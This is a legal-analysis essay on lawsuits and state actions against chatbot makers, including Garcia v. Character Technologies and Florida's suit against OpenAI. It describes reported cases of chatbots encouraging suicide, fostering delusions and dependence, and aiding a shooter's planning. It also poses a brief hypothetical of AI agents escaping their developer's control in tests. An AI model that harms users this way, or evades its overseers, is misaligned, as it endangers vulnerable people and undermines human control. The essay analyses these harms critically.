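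Once someone files a document with the court to support an argument, a judge needs a stronger reason to seal it than to keep discovery documents private, because Americans have a presumptive right to read court records. In July 2025, OpenAI lost a bid to keep some filings in the copyright litigation sealed. It had argued that they contained proprietary information and technical details that would endanger data security if made public, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

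It lost again on 3 December 2026, this time over the chats of the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who killed eight people in British Columbia that February. The survivors and families who are suing OpenAI had no right to open the shooter's account, so they were in a weaker position than the Raines. OpenAI and Altman wanted the court to keep all the chats sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes how Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dealt with their reasons:

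- **The police investigation.** OpenAI pointed out that Canada's federal police were still investigating the shooting. Corley replied that the police had not asked her to seal anything.
- **Privacy law in British Columbia.** She called OpenAI's reference to it "vague". Nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month, and the provincial government, which is also suing OpenAI, wanted the chats released.
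- **The Stored Communications Act.** This federal law restricts when companies can disclose the contents of users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that it applies to ChatGPT.

The argument about the Stored Communications Act could affect many other cases. The Act has no exception for ordinary civil subpoenas, so if it covered ChatGPT, people hurt by another user would find it very hard to get that user's chats from OpenAI. But Corley's finding is narrow, and another judge might hear a better version of the argument.

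Corley ordered the release for 8 December but held back conversations about making explosives and other weapons, which the plaintiffs had wanted to redact. The plaintiffs had also asked her to remove possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused, because the case is partly about how ChatGPT responded to violent sexual prompts from someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. Many of the chats were already public by then. The magazine Mother Jones had published two articles on them that autumn, relying in part on unnamed sources.

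### Settlements that keep the record closed

A settlement usually stops discovery, so the plaintiffs can't request any more documents. The protective order normally stays in force, and it often requires the plaintiffs' lawyers to return or destroy what they received. The settlement may also bar the plaintiffs from revealing the amount or discussing what they learned. Character.AI and the families who sued it did not publish the terms of their settlements.

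Companies want confidentiality because the next plaintiff can use a published settlement sum as a starting point for negotiations and published documents to help build a case. They also say, often correctly, that the files contain trade secrets. Some families want confidentiality too, whether to stop strangers reading a dead child's most private messages or because they are tired of reporters. A company may also pay more for silence, and it is hard to tell a family with medical bills to refuse that money for the public's sake.

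Confidential settlements can harm people who keep using a product without knowing it is dangerous. Firestone settled lawsuits over failing tyres confidentially during the 1990s, and most drivers learned of the danger only around the time of the recall in 2000. A chatbot company can change its product within days, and a secret settlement might matter less if the company has already fixed the problem, but nobody outside the company can check this without the documents.

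Some states limit this secrecy. Florida, where Garcia sued, makes agreements unenforceable if they conceal a "public hazard", which can include a product that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. A chatbot that encourages suicide seems to fit this definition. Character.AI could reply that it has since changed its chatbots and restricted what minors can do. It is unclear how a court would rule. A stronger rule would let families keep their payments and private messages confidential while preventing companies from hiding test results that bear on safety. Such a rule might make some companies less willing to settle, but judges already make similar distinctions when they redact court filings.

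### How evidence moves between private and public cases

Detailed allegations in a complaint can also be enough to get officials' attention. The states' investigation of Character.AI followed Garcia's lawsuit, and the FTC's chatbot study followed the Raines'. Neither family had obtained internal company documents through a trial by then.

Sworn evidence takes longer to arrive, but it is much more useful, and it can come from a case about something other than a safety failure. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable mission. *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a federal judge sent the case to a jury trial in January 2026, to start in late April. At the trial, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his private diary to the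 jury. Few bereaved families could have paid for the years of litigation it took to reach that trial.

Florida quoted the diary within weeks, in the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June. The state says that OpenAI's executives were planning to make a profit as early as 2017, and points to an entry that reads "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit". The footnotes cite press coverage of the trial, so Florida did not need Musk's help or a subpoena to use the diary. The diary is decent evidence that OpenAI's leaders had doubts about remaining a nonprofit, but weak evidence about the safety of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five years later.

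Private plaintiffs also use evidence from each other's lawsuits. The Raines cite the transcript of a June 2025 hearing in the copyright litigation to show that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse certain requests. They ask why the company blocked requests for song lyrics more firmly than conversations about suicide. OpenAI will have difficulty disputing a description of its technology that it gave to another judge.

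Evidence moves less easily from governments to families, because investigators' files are mostly confidential. But a family can ask the company for copies of everything it gave the government, which lawyers call cloned discovery. Companies often object that the investigation was about something else, and judges disagree about how specific the family's request must be. When a judge allows the request, the family saves a lot of work because the government has already made the company find the documents.

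Plaintiffs' other source of information is a government lawsuit. California's complaint against OpenAI is public, so any family can now quote it, but it is about cyberattacks and would be of little use to a family suing over a suicide. States can help much more if they require companies to publish internal documents as a condition of settling. Minnesota did so in 1998, when its settlement with the tobacco companies opened tens of millions of pages of their files to the public. Smokers and their families have used those documents in court ever since.

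No private plaintiff in the chatbot cases appears to have used documents from a state investigation yet, but the opportunities to do so are increasing. Bernard and Hendrix point out that, after the October suits, nine state courts were due to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI at the same time. Oregon has since sued too. OpenAI can ask each judge for a protective order, but if one judge unseals a document, every other plaintiff can use it.

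## What injured users and families must prove

To win a civil case, a plaintiff must prove that every element of a legally recognised claim is more likely true than not. Careless or greedy behaviour does not by itself make a company liable, so a jury that finds its internal emails appalling may still have to decide in its favour. Families suing over chatbots usually plead both negligence and product liability, because much of the same evidence supports both and only one needs to succeed.

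### The elements, applied to a chatbot

Negligence has four elements:

- Duty: the company had a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm.
- Breach: it took less care than a reasonable company would have.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. Lawyers call this second requirement proximate cause.
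- Damage: the plaintiff suffered an injury for which the law gives compensation.

Suppose a company's tests show that its chatbot stops recommending crisis lines after an hour of conversation. The company releases it anyway, and a user dies after talking to it for three hours. The test results are good evidence that the company could foresee the danger and did too little about it. They are much weaker evidence of causation, because the family has to show that a better response would probably have saved this user.

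In most states, a plaintiff in a product liability case can win without proving that the company was careless. Under this rule, called strict liability, the plaintiff must prove that the product had a defect when the company sold it and that the defect caused the injury. Courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and in many states the plaintiff must describe a safer design that the company could have used. Plaintiffs in California can choose either test. If they choose the second and show that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

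A safer chatbot might check ages, end a conversation about suicide or refuse to claim that it is human. Weighing a design's benefits against its risks is difficult because the warmth that comforts one lonely user can make another dependent. Chatbots also answer the same question differently on different days, so a plaintiff has a stronger case if they prove that the company's design tends to produce harmful replies than if they rely on a single terrible one.

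To win a failure-to-warn claim, a plaintiff must prove that the company knew or should have known about a danger, that it did not warn users adequately, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. Chatbot companies commonly tell users that the software can make mistakes. A family can argue that this warning covers factual errors but not the risk that a user will become attached to the chatbot or develop delusions.

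Damage is obvious after a death, but living plaintiffs may have more trouble proving it. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old and the others over harm to mental health. Courts have traditionally restricted claims for emotional harm without physical injury, so records of hospital treatment can be very important in such cases.

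### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed ruling on these questions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued in May 2025. Judge Anne Conway was deciding whether to dismiss Megan Garcia's case, so she had to assume Garcia's factual allegations were true.

Garcia's account begins at Google, where Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on a chatbot model called LaMDA. In 2021 Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees had raised concerns that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The two men left that November, founded Character.AI and launched its chatbots about a year later. Google began supplying the company with computing power in 2023. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's technology and rehired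 both founders.

Sewell Setzer downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. He spoke mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with her. Some of the conversations were sexual. He also used a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. A real therapist, who didn't know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

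Sewell's parents confiscated his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would say if he could come home right now. It answered, "please do my sweet king". He took his own life moments later. That exchange doesn't mention suicide, and Character.AI could have told a jury that it was role play, but Garcia also complained of characters' earlier remarks about suicide.

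Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims, the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for that claim, and the conduct must target the plaintiff or happen in her presence. Garcia learned what the app was like only after her son's death.

The rest of the case went forward. Conway found no authority for Garcia's argument that Character.AI owed Sewell a duty because its control of the chatbot created a special relationship with him. Such relationships usually involve physical custody, as when a hospital confines a patient. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it, and Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that standard.

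On failure to warn, Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers, and Conway accepted this for the time being. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, asks whether Garcia would ever have seen a warning, since she didn't use the app herself. That is a fair question for a trial. Character.AI could have put warnings in the app store or emailed parents, but to email parents it would have needed to know which users were children.

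Conway also kept Google in the case, ruling that it could be liable as a component maker because Garcia alleged that Character.AI had built its model on Google's technology and couldn't have run it without Google's computers. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted a wrong, based on Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers. Goldman, a law professor who often criticises broad readings of internet companies' liability, worries that the decision would make any company that licenses its model responsible for what others build with it. He also points out that Google might later have shown that the problems its researchers found had been fixed.

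Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. She allowed 90 days of limited discovery, after which the founders could argue again that a Florida court had no power over them. Her ruling doesn't discuss Section 230 or whether suicide breaks the chain of causation. The case settled in January 2026, so she never had to answer those questions. Her ruling does not bind other judges.

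### Is a chatbot a product?

Character.AI argued that it provides a service, and that product liability does not cover ideas and words. Ample precedent supported this argument. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a federal court in Connecticut rejected a product liability claim from a mother who blamed the video game *Mortal Kombat* for her son's stabbing. An appeals court had already refused to extend strict liability to the text and pictures of *Dungeons & Dragons*.

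Garcia argued that the app had many features of a product, regardless of what its characters said. Conway drew on a 2022 Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. The trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim concerned its design and not the ideas in it. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concern defects in the app, such as missing age checks, missing tools for reporting problems and characters programmed with human mannerisms, but not to the extent that they concern the ideas a character expressed.

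Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that designing an app is itself expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's flaws without discussing its content. He adds that a missing age check can't be a defect if the Constitution forbids the government to require one. The Supreme Court weakened that last argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages, although chatbots carry much more than pornography.

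Conway's distinction works quite well for age checks, which a company can add without changing what its chatbot says. It is less convincing for sycophancy. A family can say that the company trained its model to flatter people, which is a design choice, but the flattery consists entirely of words, and the family will prove it with transcripts. Judges may well disagree about sycophancy claims, which matter more to the suits against OpenAI than claims about missing reporting tools do.

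OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT is a product. If it wins that argument, plaintiffs can't claim strict liability but can still sue for negligence, where they have to prove that the company was careless. Congress could settle the matter by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*).

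### When the user's own act comes between

Courts have long treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, so those who contributed to the person's despair are not liable for the death. Exceptions vary by state. A defendant may be liable if it had custody of the person, as a jail does, or if its wrongdoing caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist the impulse.

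*Nally v. Grace Community Church*, a 1988 California Supreme Court decision, is an awkward precedent for families suing in the state. The parents of a 24-year-old sued a church whose pastors had counselled him before his suicide. The court held that counsellors who weren't professional therapists had no duty to prevent it. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot's maker has even less responsibility than a pastor who counsels someone in person. Families can reply that the chatbot encouraged suicide and was dangerously designed, whereas the Nallys complained mainly that the pastors had failed to refer their son to a professional.

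A court can find that words alone caused a suicide. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide after he hesitated. But Carter knew he was in immediate danger, while a chatbot company usually has only automated signals about one user among millions. Plaintiffs have to persuade a court that those signals gave the company enough knowledge, or that a bad design makes it liable without such knowledge.

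In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly told him that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him. Both estates have sued OpenAI, his in federal court and hers in state court. Adams's estate must show that OpenAI owed her a duty even though her son was the user, and that his crime did not break the chain of causation. Soelberg's estate must show that ChatGPT caused his suicide, and a jury may have little sympathy for a man who killed his mother.

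Both estates must also address other possible causes. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Soelberg's own estate mentions a divorce and alcohol abuse in its complaint, but asserts that the deaths would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. OpenAI's wrongdoing needn't be the only cause, so Soelberg's earlier troubles don't excuse the company if ChatGPT made him violent. The claim fails, however, if he would have become violent anyway.

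Judge Richard Seeborg treated the two deaths separately when he refused to pause the federal case in April 2026. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that federal courts may defer to a parallel state case only in "exceptional" circumstances. Seeborg reasoned that two questions might have different answers: whether the model caused Adams's death by encouraging violence against others, and whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm. He did not rule on either question, but his reasoning implies that OpenAI could be liable for one death and not the other.

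The victims of the Florida State University shooting have the hardest causation problem, because they had no connection with ChatGPT. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people on the campus in Tallahassee. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in federal court on 10 May 2026. According to Rinkerman's summary, she alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions, told him about weapons and helped him work out when the campus would be busiest. She also alleges that it had no proper way of passing dangerous conversations to a human reviewer.

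One of Joshi's claims is negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for lending a car to an obviously drunk driver. Joshi argues that OpenAI could have suspended the gunman's account but did not. The comparison depends on what OpenAI knew, because someone who lends a car can usually see whether the driver is drunk.

Reese Gourley, a survivor of the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI responded to one woman's suit by arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). By October it was asking the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that it isn't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not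 a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

OpenAI has a strong argument if each answer is considered separately. Anyone can find out when a student building is busy, and a librarian who answered that question wouldn't be liable for a shooting. The plaintiffs have a much better case if the whole conversation showed what the user wanted the answers for. OpenAI's records can establish whether it did, and its records in other shootings may be more damaging. The company has acknowledged banning the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account about eight months before that attack without telling the police, which makes it difficult to claim that it had no hint of danger.

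The court had apparently not ruled on the Florida motions by early December 2026. No jury appears to have returned a verdict in any case over a death or injury linked to a chatbot, so nobody yet knows how jurors will divide responsibility between a company and its user.

### Is the output protected speech?

The First Amendment restricts the government, but it can also protect a defendant in a private lawsuit, because a court that orders someone to pay for their words is using government power. Judges have often dismissed suits that blamed songs, films and games for deaths. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's music had led a 19-year-old to kill himself. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes how Character.AI relied on these cases. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what its characters said, and that the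 court order Garcia wanted would fundamentally change those characters.

Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". She reasoned that courts protect video games because the games communicate ideas, and that the defendants had listed similarities between chatbots and other media without explaining why words put together by a language model express anything. She relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being is still making an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to an AI.

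This is probably the weakest part of the ruling. Goldman objects that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. He also notes that Barrett wrote only for herself, so her questions aren't binding law. FIRE, a free speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the issue has profound implications for a tool people use to find information and create knowledge. If chatbot output had no protection, a state could presumably ban chatbots from criticising its governor.

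The group wanted an appeals court to hear the question immediately. According to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In July 2025, Conway denied permission for an appeal, and the settlement then ended any chance of one.

Plaintiffs can win even if AI output counts as speech. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed it. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended to help criminals, and few AI companies will concede that. A better argument may be that the judges who protected Osbourne's record company were considering a song that was the same for every listener, whereas a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just told it that he wants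 to die.

Joshi has made a version of this argument in the Florida State case, saying that free speech can't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The suits are likely to do best when they focus on conduct other than speech, such as releasing a model without testing it in long conversations. OpenAI will answer that any danger from skipping those tests still comes from what the model says.

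### Section 230 and text that the model wrote

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user posts instructions for self-harm on Facebook, Meta can usually get a lawsuit over the post dismissed. The law defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

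Joshi addressed this defence in her complaint before OpenAI could raise it. She argues that OpenAI created ChatGPT's answers, so it cannot attribute them to another provider. That reading fits the statute's words well. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect content an AI generates, though a remark in a hearing has no legal force.

A company could respond that its model rearranges what other people wrote and follows the user's instructions. Courts have protected search engines that automatically display extracts from other websites, and a chatbot that accurately quotes a web page looks rather similar. The argument is much less persuasive for the sentence "please do my sweet king", which no third party wrote to Sewell.

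Character.AI's case is more complicated because its users can create characters by writing a name, a description and a definition. If a user defines an abusive character, the company may be able to claim immunity for that definition. Garcia alleged that custom characters still depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, which would make the company at least partly responsible for their output. No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text generated by a chatbot in an injury case. Companies may be reluctant to raise that defense because arguing that they did not create the output is hard to reconcile with claiming it as their protected speech.

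### Terms of service and arbitration clauses

Most chatbot users click to accept terms they haven't read. These terms often require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute without a jury and usually out of public view. Federal law requires courts to enforce most arbitration clauses. The terms may also cap what the company has to pay.

One mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that her autistic teenage son had suffered "online grooming and psychological abuse" through Character.AI. She said the company had tried to force her into arbitration and cap its liability at $100, based on terms he had supposedly accepted at 15. Character.AI has denied asserting that cap in her case.

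Minors can generally cancel their contracts, and families can usually rely on the same right after a child's death. In her complaint, Garcia cancelled any agreement between Sewell and Character.AI. Conway mentioned the cancellation only when she allowed a claim for the return of Sewell's subscription fees and the value of his data, so she did not decide whether an arbitration clause would have bound Garcia.

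Adults have fewer ways to avoid arbitration. An adult who blames ChatGPT for his own delusions accepted OpenAI's terms himself, so he would probably need to show that he opted out in time or that the arbitration clause was unfair. If an adult user dies, the result can depend on the state. California usually lets relatives bring their own wrongful death claim in court even if the dead person agreed to arbitrate, while Florida's Supreme Court held in 2013 that such an agreement binds the estate. Strangers whom a user hurts never accepted the terms, so OpenAI would have little basis for holding the Florida State victims to them.

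Companies also cite their terms of use to argue that a user misused the product, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit. This argument seldom defeats a case by itself. A company must design for foreseeable misuse, and in California a jury that finds the user partly at fault reduces the award by the user's share of the fault.

### Harms that these claims leave out

Tort law suits the Garcia case because Garcia lost one son, blamed one app and had transcripts. If a chatbot instead made ten million people slightly lonelier, the total harm could be enormous, but no single user would have lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. A class action, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position, is meant to solve this problem. Bernard and Hendrix mention a proposed class action against OpenAI in October 2026 over the collection of children's data. The procedure suits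 data collection because a company treats most users alike, but it doesn't suit loneliness because each user's life is different and the company could demand to examine each one.

Even when a chatbot causes serious harm, it can be impossible to tell which users it harmed. If heavy use raised the risk of suicide by 20%, then out of every 120 suicides among heavy users, 100 would have happened anyway and the chatbot would be responsible for 20. The probability that it was responsible for any particular death would be about 17%. Each family needs to show a probability above 50%, so with only statistics as evidence, none would win, and the company would pay nothing for any of the 20 deaths. The risk would have to more than double before such evidence was enough. Chat logs can help some families by showing what the chatbot told a particular person, but not if the harm came from gradual changes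 in sleep, friendships or mood that the messages don't record.

Tort law also offers little remedy before anyone is hurt. If OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped its control in tests but damaged nothing outside the company, nobody would have a claim for damages. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals, but had sent only 1,853 of their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 people could not sue for damages in federal court over the false label, because the risk that someone would see it was not a concrete injury.

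Garcia also accused Character.AI of violating consumer protection law by deceiving users with characters that claimed to be real people. Conway noted that a private plaintiff can recover under Florida's statute only by showing that the deception caused actual damages. A parent who discovered the same characters before her child came to any harm might get a court order against the deception, but she could expect little money beyond the $9.99 a month that the family had paid.

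## What a state must prove when it sues

When Florida's attorney general sues under the state's consumer protection law, he has to prove that a company misled consumers or treated them unfairly. A parent who sues under the same law has to show what the company's deception cost her, but the attorney general doesn't have to find anyone who lost money, and he can sue before the product has hurt anybody.

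Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot never discusses sex with children, but its own tests show that it does in one conversation out of ten. An attorney general can sue as soon as the company publishes the claim, with the test results as the main evidence, while a family can do little until a child is harmed. In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the privacy group EPIC writes that "No law has an AI exemption," so the attorney general doesn't have to wait for a law about chatbots.

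### Deception and unfairness

The Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act is fairly typical of state consumer protection laws. Under it, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" and to leave that person worse off. The test covers what a company leaves out as well as what it says, so silence about a known danger can be deceptive. The state doesn't have to prove that any particular person believed the claim, or that the company meant to deceive. The statutes of Arizona and Iowa, two of the states that sued OpenAI in October, explicitly make a deceptive practice illegal whether or not anyone "has in fact been misled".

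The company's state of mind matters mainly for civil penalties. Florida can collect them only for willful violations, but a violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company whose own tests contradict its advertising would struggle to deny that it should have known.

Florida courts have used two tests for unfairness. Under the older one, a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. The newer one has three parts: the practice causes substantial injury, consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided it, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The newer test gives judges more guidance, since people disagree about what is immoral.

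To challenge a missing age check under the newer test, for example, Florida would have to show that children were hurt because OpenAI let them use ChatGPT, and that neither they nor their parents could reasonably have prevented the harm. OpenAI could reply that age checks give adults a little less privacy and convenience. The court would then weigh the harms of having no age check against the benefits. That comparison is much easier for Florida than one between all of ChatGPT's harms and all of its benefits. Florida nevertheless alleges that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh any benefit of using it, which is hard to prove about a product that hundreds of millions of people choose to use.

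An injury can be substantial because it does a little harm to a lot of people. This helps a state with the statistical problem that defeats individual families. If heavy use of a chatbot raised the risk of suicide by 20%, the state would have to prove that increase, but it could then point to the extra deaths without showing which suicides the chatbot caused.

### What the state can avoid

The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so a court can punish OpenAI for falsely calling ChatGPT safe without deciding whether ChatGPT's answers are protected speech. Section 230 doesn't protect the company either, because OpenAI wrote its own advertisements. OpenAI also can't rely on an arbitration clause that its users accepted. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a federal agency could sue over the firing of a worker who had agreed to arbitrate, because the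 agency itself had made no such agreement. State courts have generally applied the same reasoning to attorneys general.

The state loses some of these advantages when it challenges the product instead of the advertising. If Florida argues that it was unfair for ChatGPT to explain how a gun works, OpenAI can answer that the state is punishing it for giving out lawful information. When the state seeks compensation for consumers, it must also prove that the violation caused their losses.

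A company sued for deception can argue that its statement was puffery. Puffery is a vague boast, such as "the best coffee in town", that the law allows because no sensible person takes it literally. The more general a safety claim is, the easier it is to defend as puffery.

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, according to Semafor's *Florida sues OpenAI over safety concerns* (2026). It sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman in rural Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's 83-page complaint has ten counts, or separate legal claims.

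| Count | Claim | What Florida has to show |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unfair practices | ChatGPT's design and marketing meet one of the tests for unfairness |
| II | Unconscionable practices | Users had no meaningful choice and got unreasonably one-sided terms |
| III | Deceptive practices | OpenAI's claims or omissions were likely to mislead reasonable consumers |
| IV | Unfair practices involving children's data | OpenAI broke the federal rules on collecting data from children under 13 |
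| V, VI | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI's carelessness caused harm; for gross negligence, it consciously disregarded the danger |
| VII, VIII | Strict liability for design and warnings | ChatGPT is a product, and a defect or missing warning caused harm |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI knowingly made a false claim, and consumers relied on it |
| X | Public nuisance | OpenAI harmed the health or safety of the community |

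Counts V to IX are tort claims much like those that families bring. Florida therefore has to argue about products and causation, which it could have avoided by suing only under its consumer protection law. It probably added these claims to ask for more money, since it reserves the right to seek punitive damages on several of them. Florida says little about how harm to individual users became a loss to the state.

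The public nuisance count is risky. States have traditionally used nuisance law against problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of a lawful product. But in August 2026 New Mexico won a $567 million order against Meta to abate, or clean up, a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

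### The statements that Florida calls false

Florida begins its complaint with a screenshot from ChatGPT's website, in which OpenAI describes the chatbot as "built with safety in mind" (Mealey's, *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The full text of the first numbered paragraph, "Not so," denies that claim.

The most promising target is probably a line from OpenAI's LinkedIn page, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". "By default" suggests that the protection works without parents doing anything. Florida alleges that the free version doesn't check ages and that parents get alerts only if the family has linked its accounts, and then only in "limited situations". OpenAI can answer that its age prediction system protects teenagers whose parents have done nothing. A court could settle this by looking at how the software behaves.

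The same sentence appears in the fraud count, where it will be harder to use because Florida would have to prove that OpenAI knew the claim was false and that consumers relied on it when they decided to use ChatGPT. The state alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT wasn't safe for teenagers. Proving that OpenAI should have known is enough for a civil penalty but normally not for fraud.

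Other statements are closer to puffery. OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission", which is an aspiration. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which few adults would take literally. Florida also argues that ChatGPT misrepresents itself as human by using the word "I" and emotional language. Most adults know they are talking to a machine, but courts can judge a claim aimed at children by how a child would understand it, so this argument may be stronger for younger users.

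Florida may have left its best example out of the deceptive statements it lists in Count III. In its history of OpenAI, Florida alleges that Altman promised 20% of the company's computing power to a team working on the risk that a very capable AI could turn against people, but that the team got 1% to 2%, mostly on the company's oldest machines. The promise was public and specified a number, so OpenAI's records could confirm or refute the allegation. OpenAI could still argue that the promise meant little to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot for homework.

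### The evidence

Much of the evidence is published research, some of which fits the claims poorly. Florida cites a finding that AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news. It also cites a psychiatrist, Andrew Clark, who found that chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to spend a month alone in her bedroom in 90% of tests. Both figures cover several chatbots, and Florida doesn't give ChatGPT's own results.

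A test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, is more relevant because its researchers posed as teenagers and talked to ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury, and it wrote suicide notes for an invented 13-year-old. If Florida can repeat that result, it will have good evidence against the claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers by default.

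In another study that Florida cites, people who used AI to diagnose themselves did no better than people who relied on themselves. This would be weak evidence in a negligence case, because it doesn't show that AI made anyone worse off. It is better evidence of deception, because Florida alleges that OpenAI encouraged people to manage their health with ChatGPT, and the study suggests that people gain little from doing so.

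Florida has more trouble proving long-term psychological harm. In a four-week trial at the MIT Media Lab, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialized less. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

Florida also quotes Altman's own warnings about AI, such as his 2015 remark that it would "most likely lead to the end of the world". The warnings show that he was aware of danger in general, but they make it harder to argue that he hid it. Florida would presumably reply that parents wouldn't learn from a warning about human extinction that a chatbot might help a child write a suicide note.

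Many of the people in Florida's complaint lived outside the state, including Adam Raine of California and Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with Xanax. Florida can use their cases to show how ChatGPT behaves, but it has to show that OpenAI misled or harmed consumers in Florida. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, tens of thousands of them under 13.

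### The claims against Altman

Altman is a defendant in every count except fraud. Florida courts can hold an executive liable under the consumer protection law if he took a direct part in the illegal conduct, or if he knew about it and had the power to stop it. An executive isn't liable just because his company broke the law.

Florida spends 31 paragraphs on Altman's career, drawing heavily on an article in The New Yorker. Much of this is about his character. Employees of his first company, Loopt, tried twice to remove him, but that isn't evidence of whether OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT are true. A few allegations are more useful. Altman allegedly told OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, but the board learned that the panel hadn't approved some of them. In 2023 he allegedly said the company's lawyers thought a model didn't need a safety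 review. When someone asked the general counsel about this, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

Together with the allegation that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, these suggest that he took part in safety decisions himself. They don't prove that consumers were deceived, because the people he allegedly misled were on his own board. Florida would have to link them to something OpenAI told the public.

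### What the investigation added

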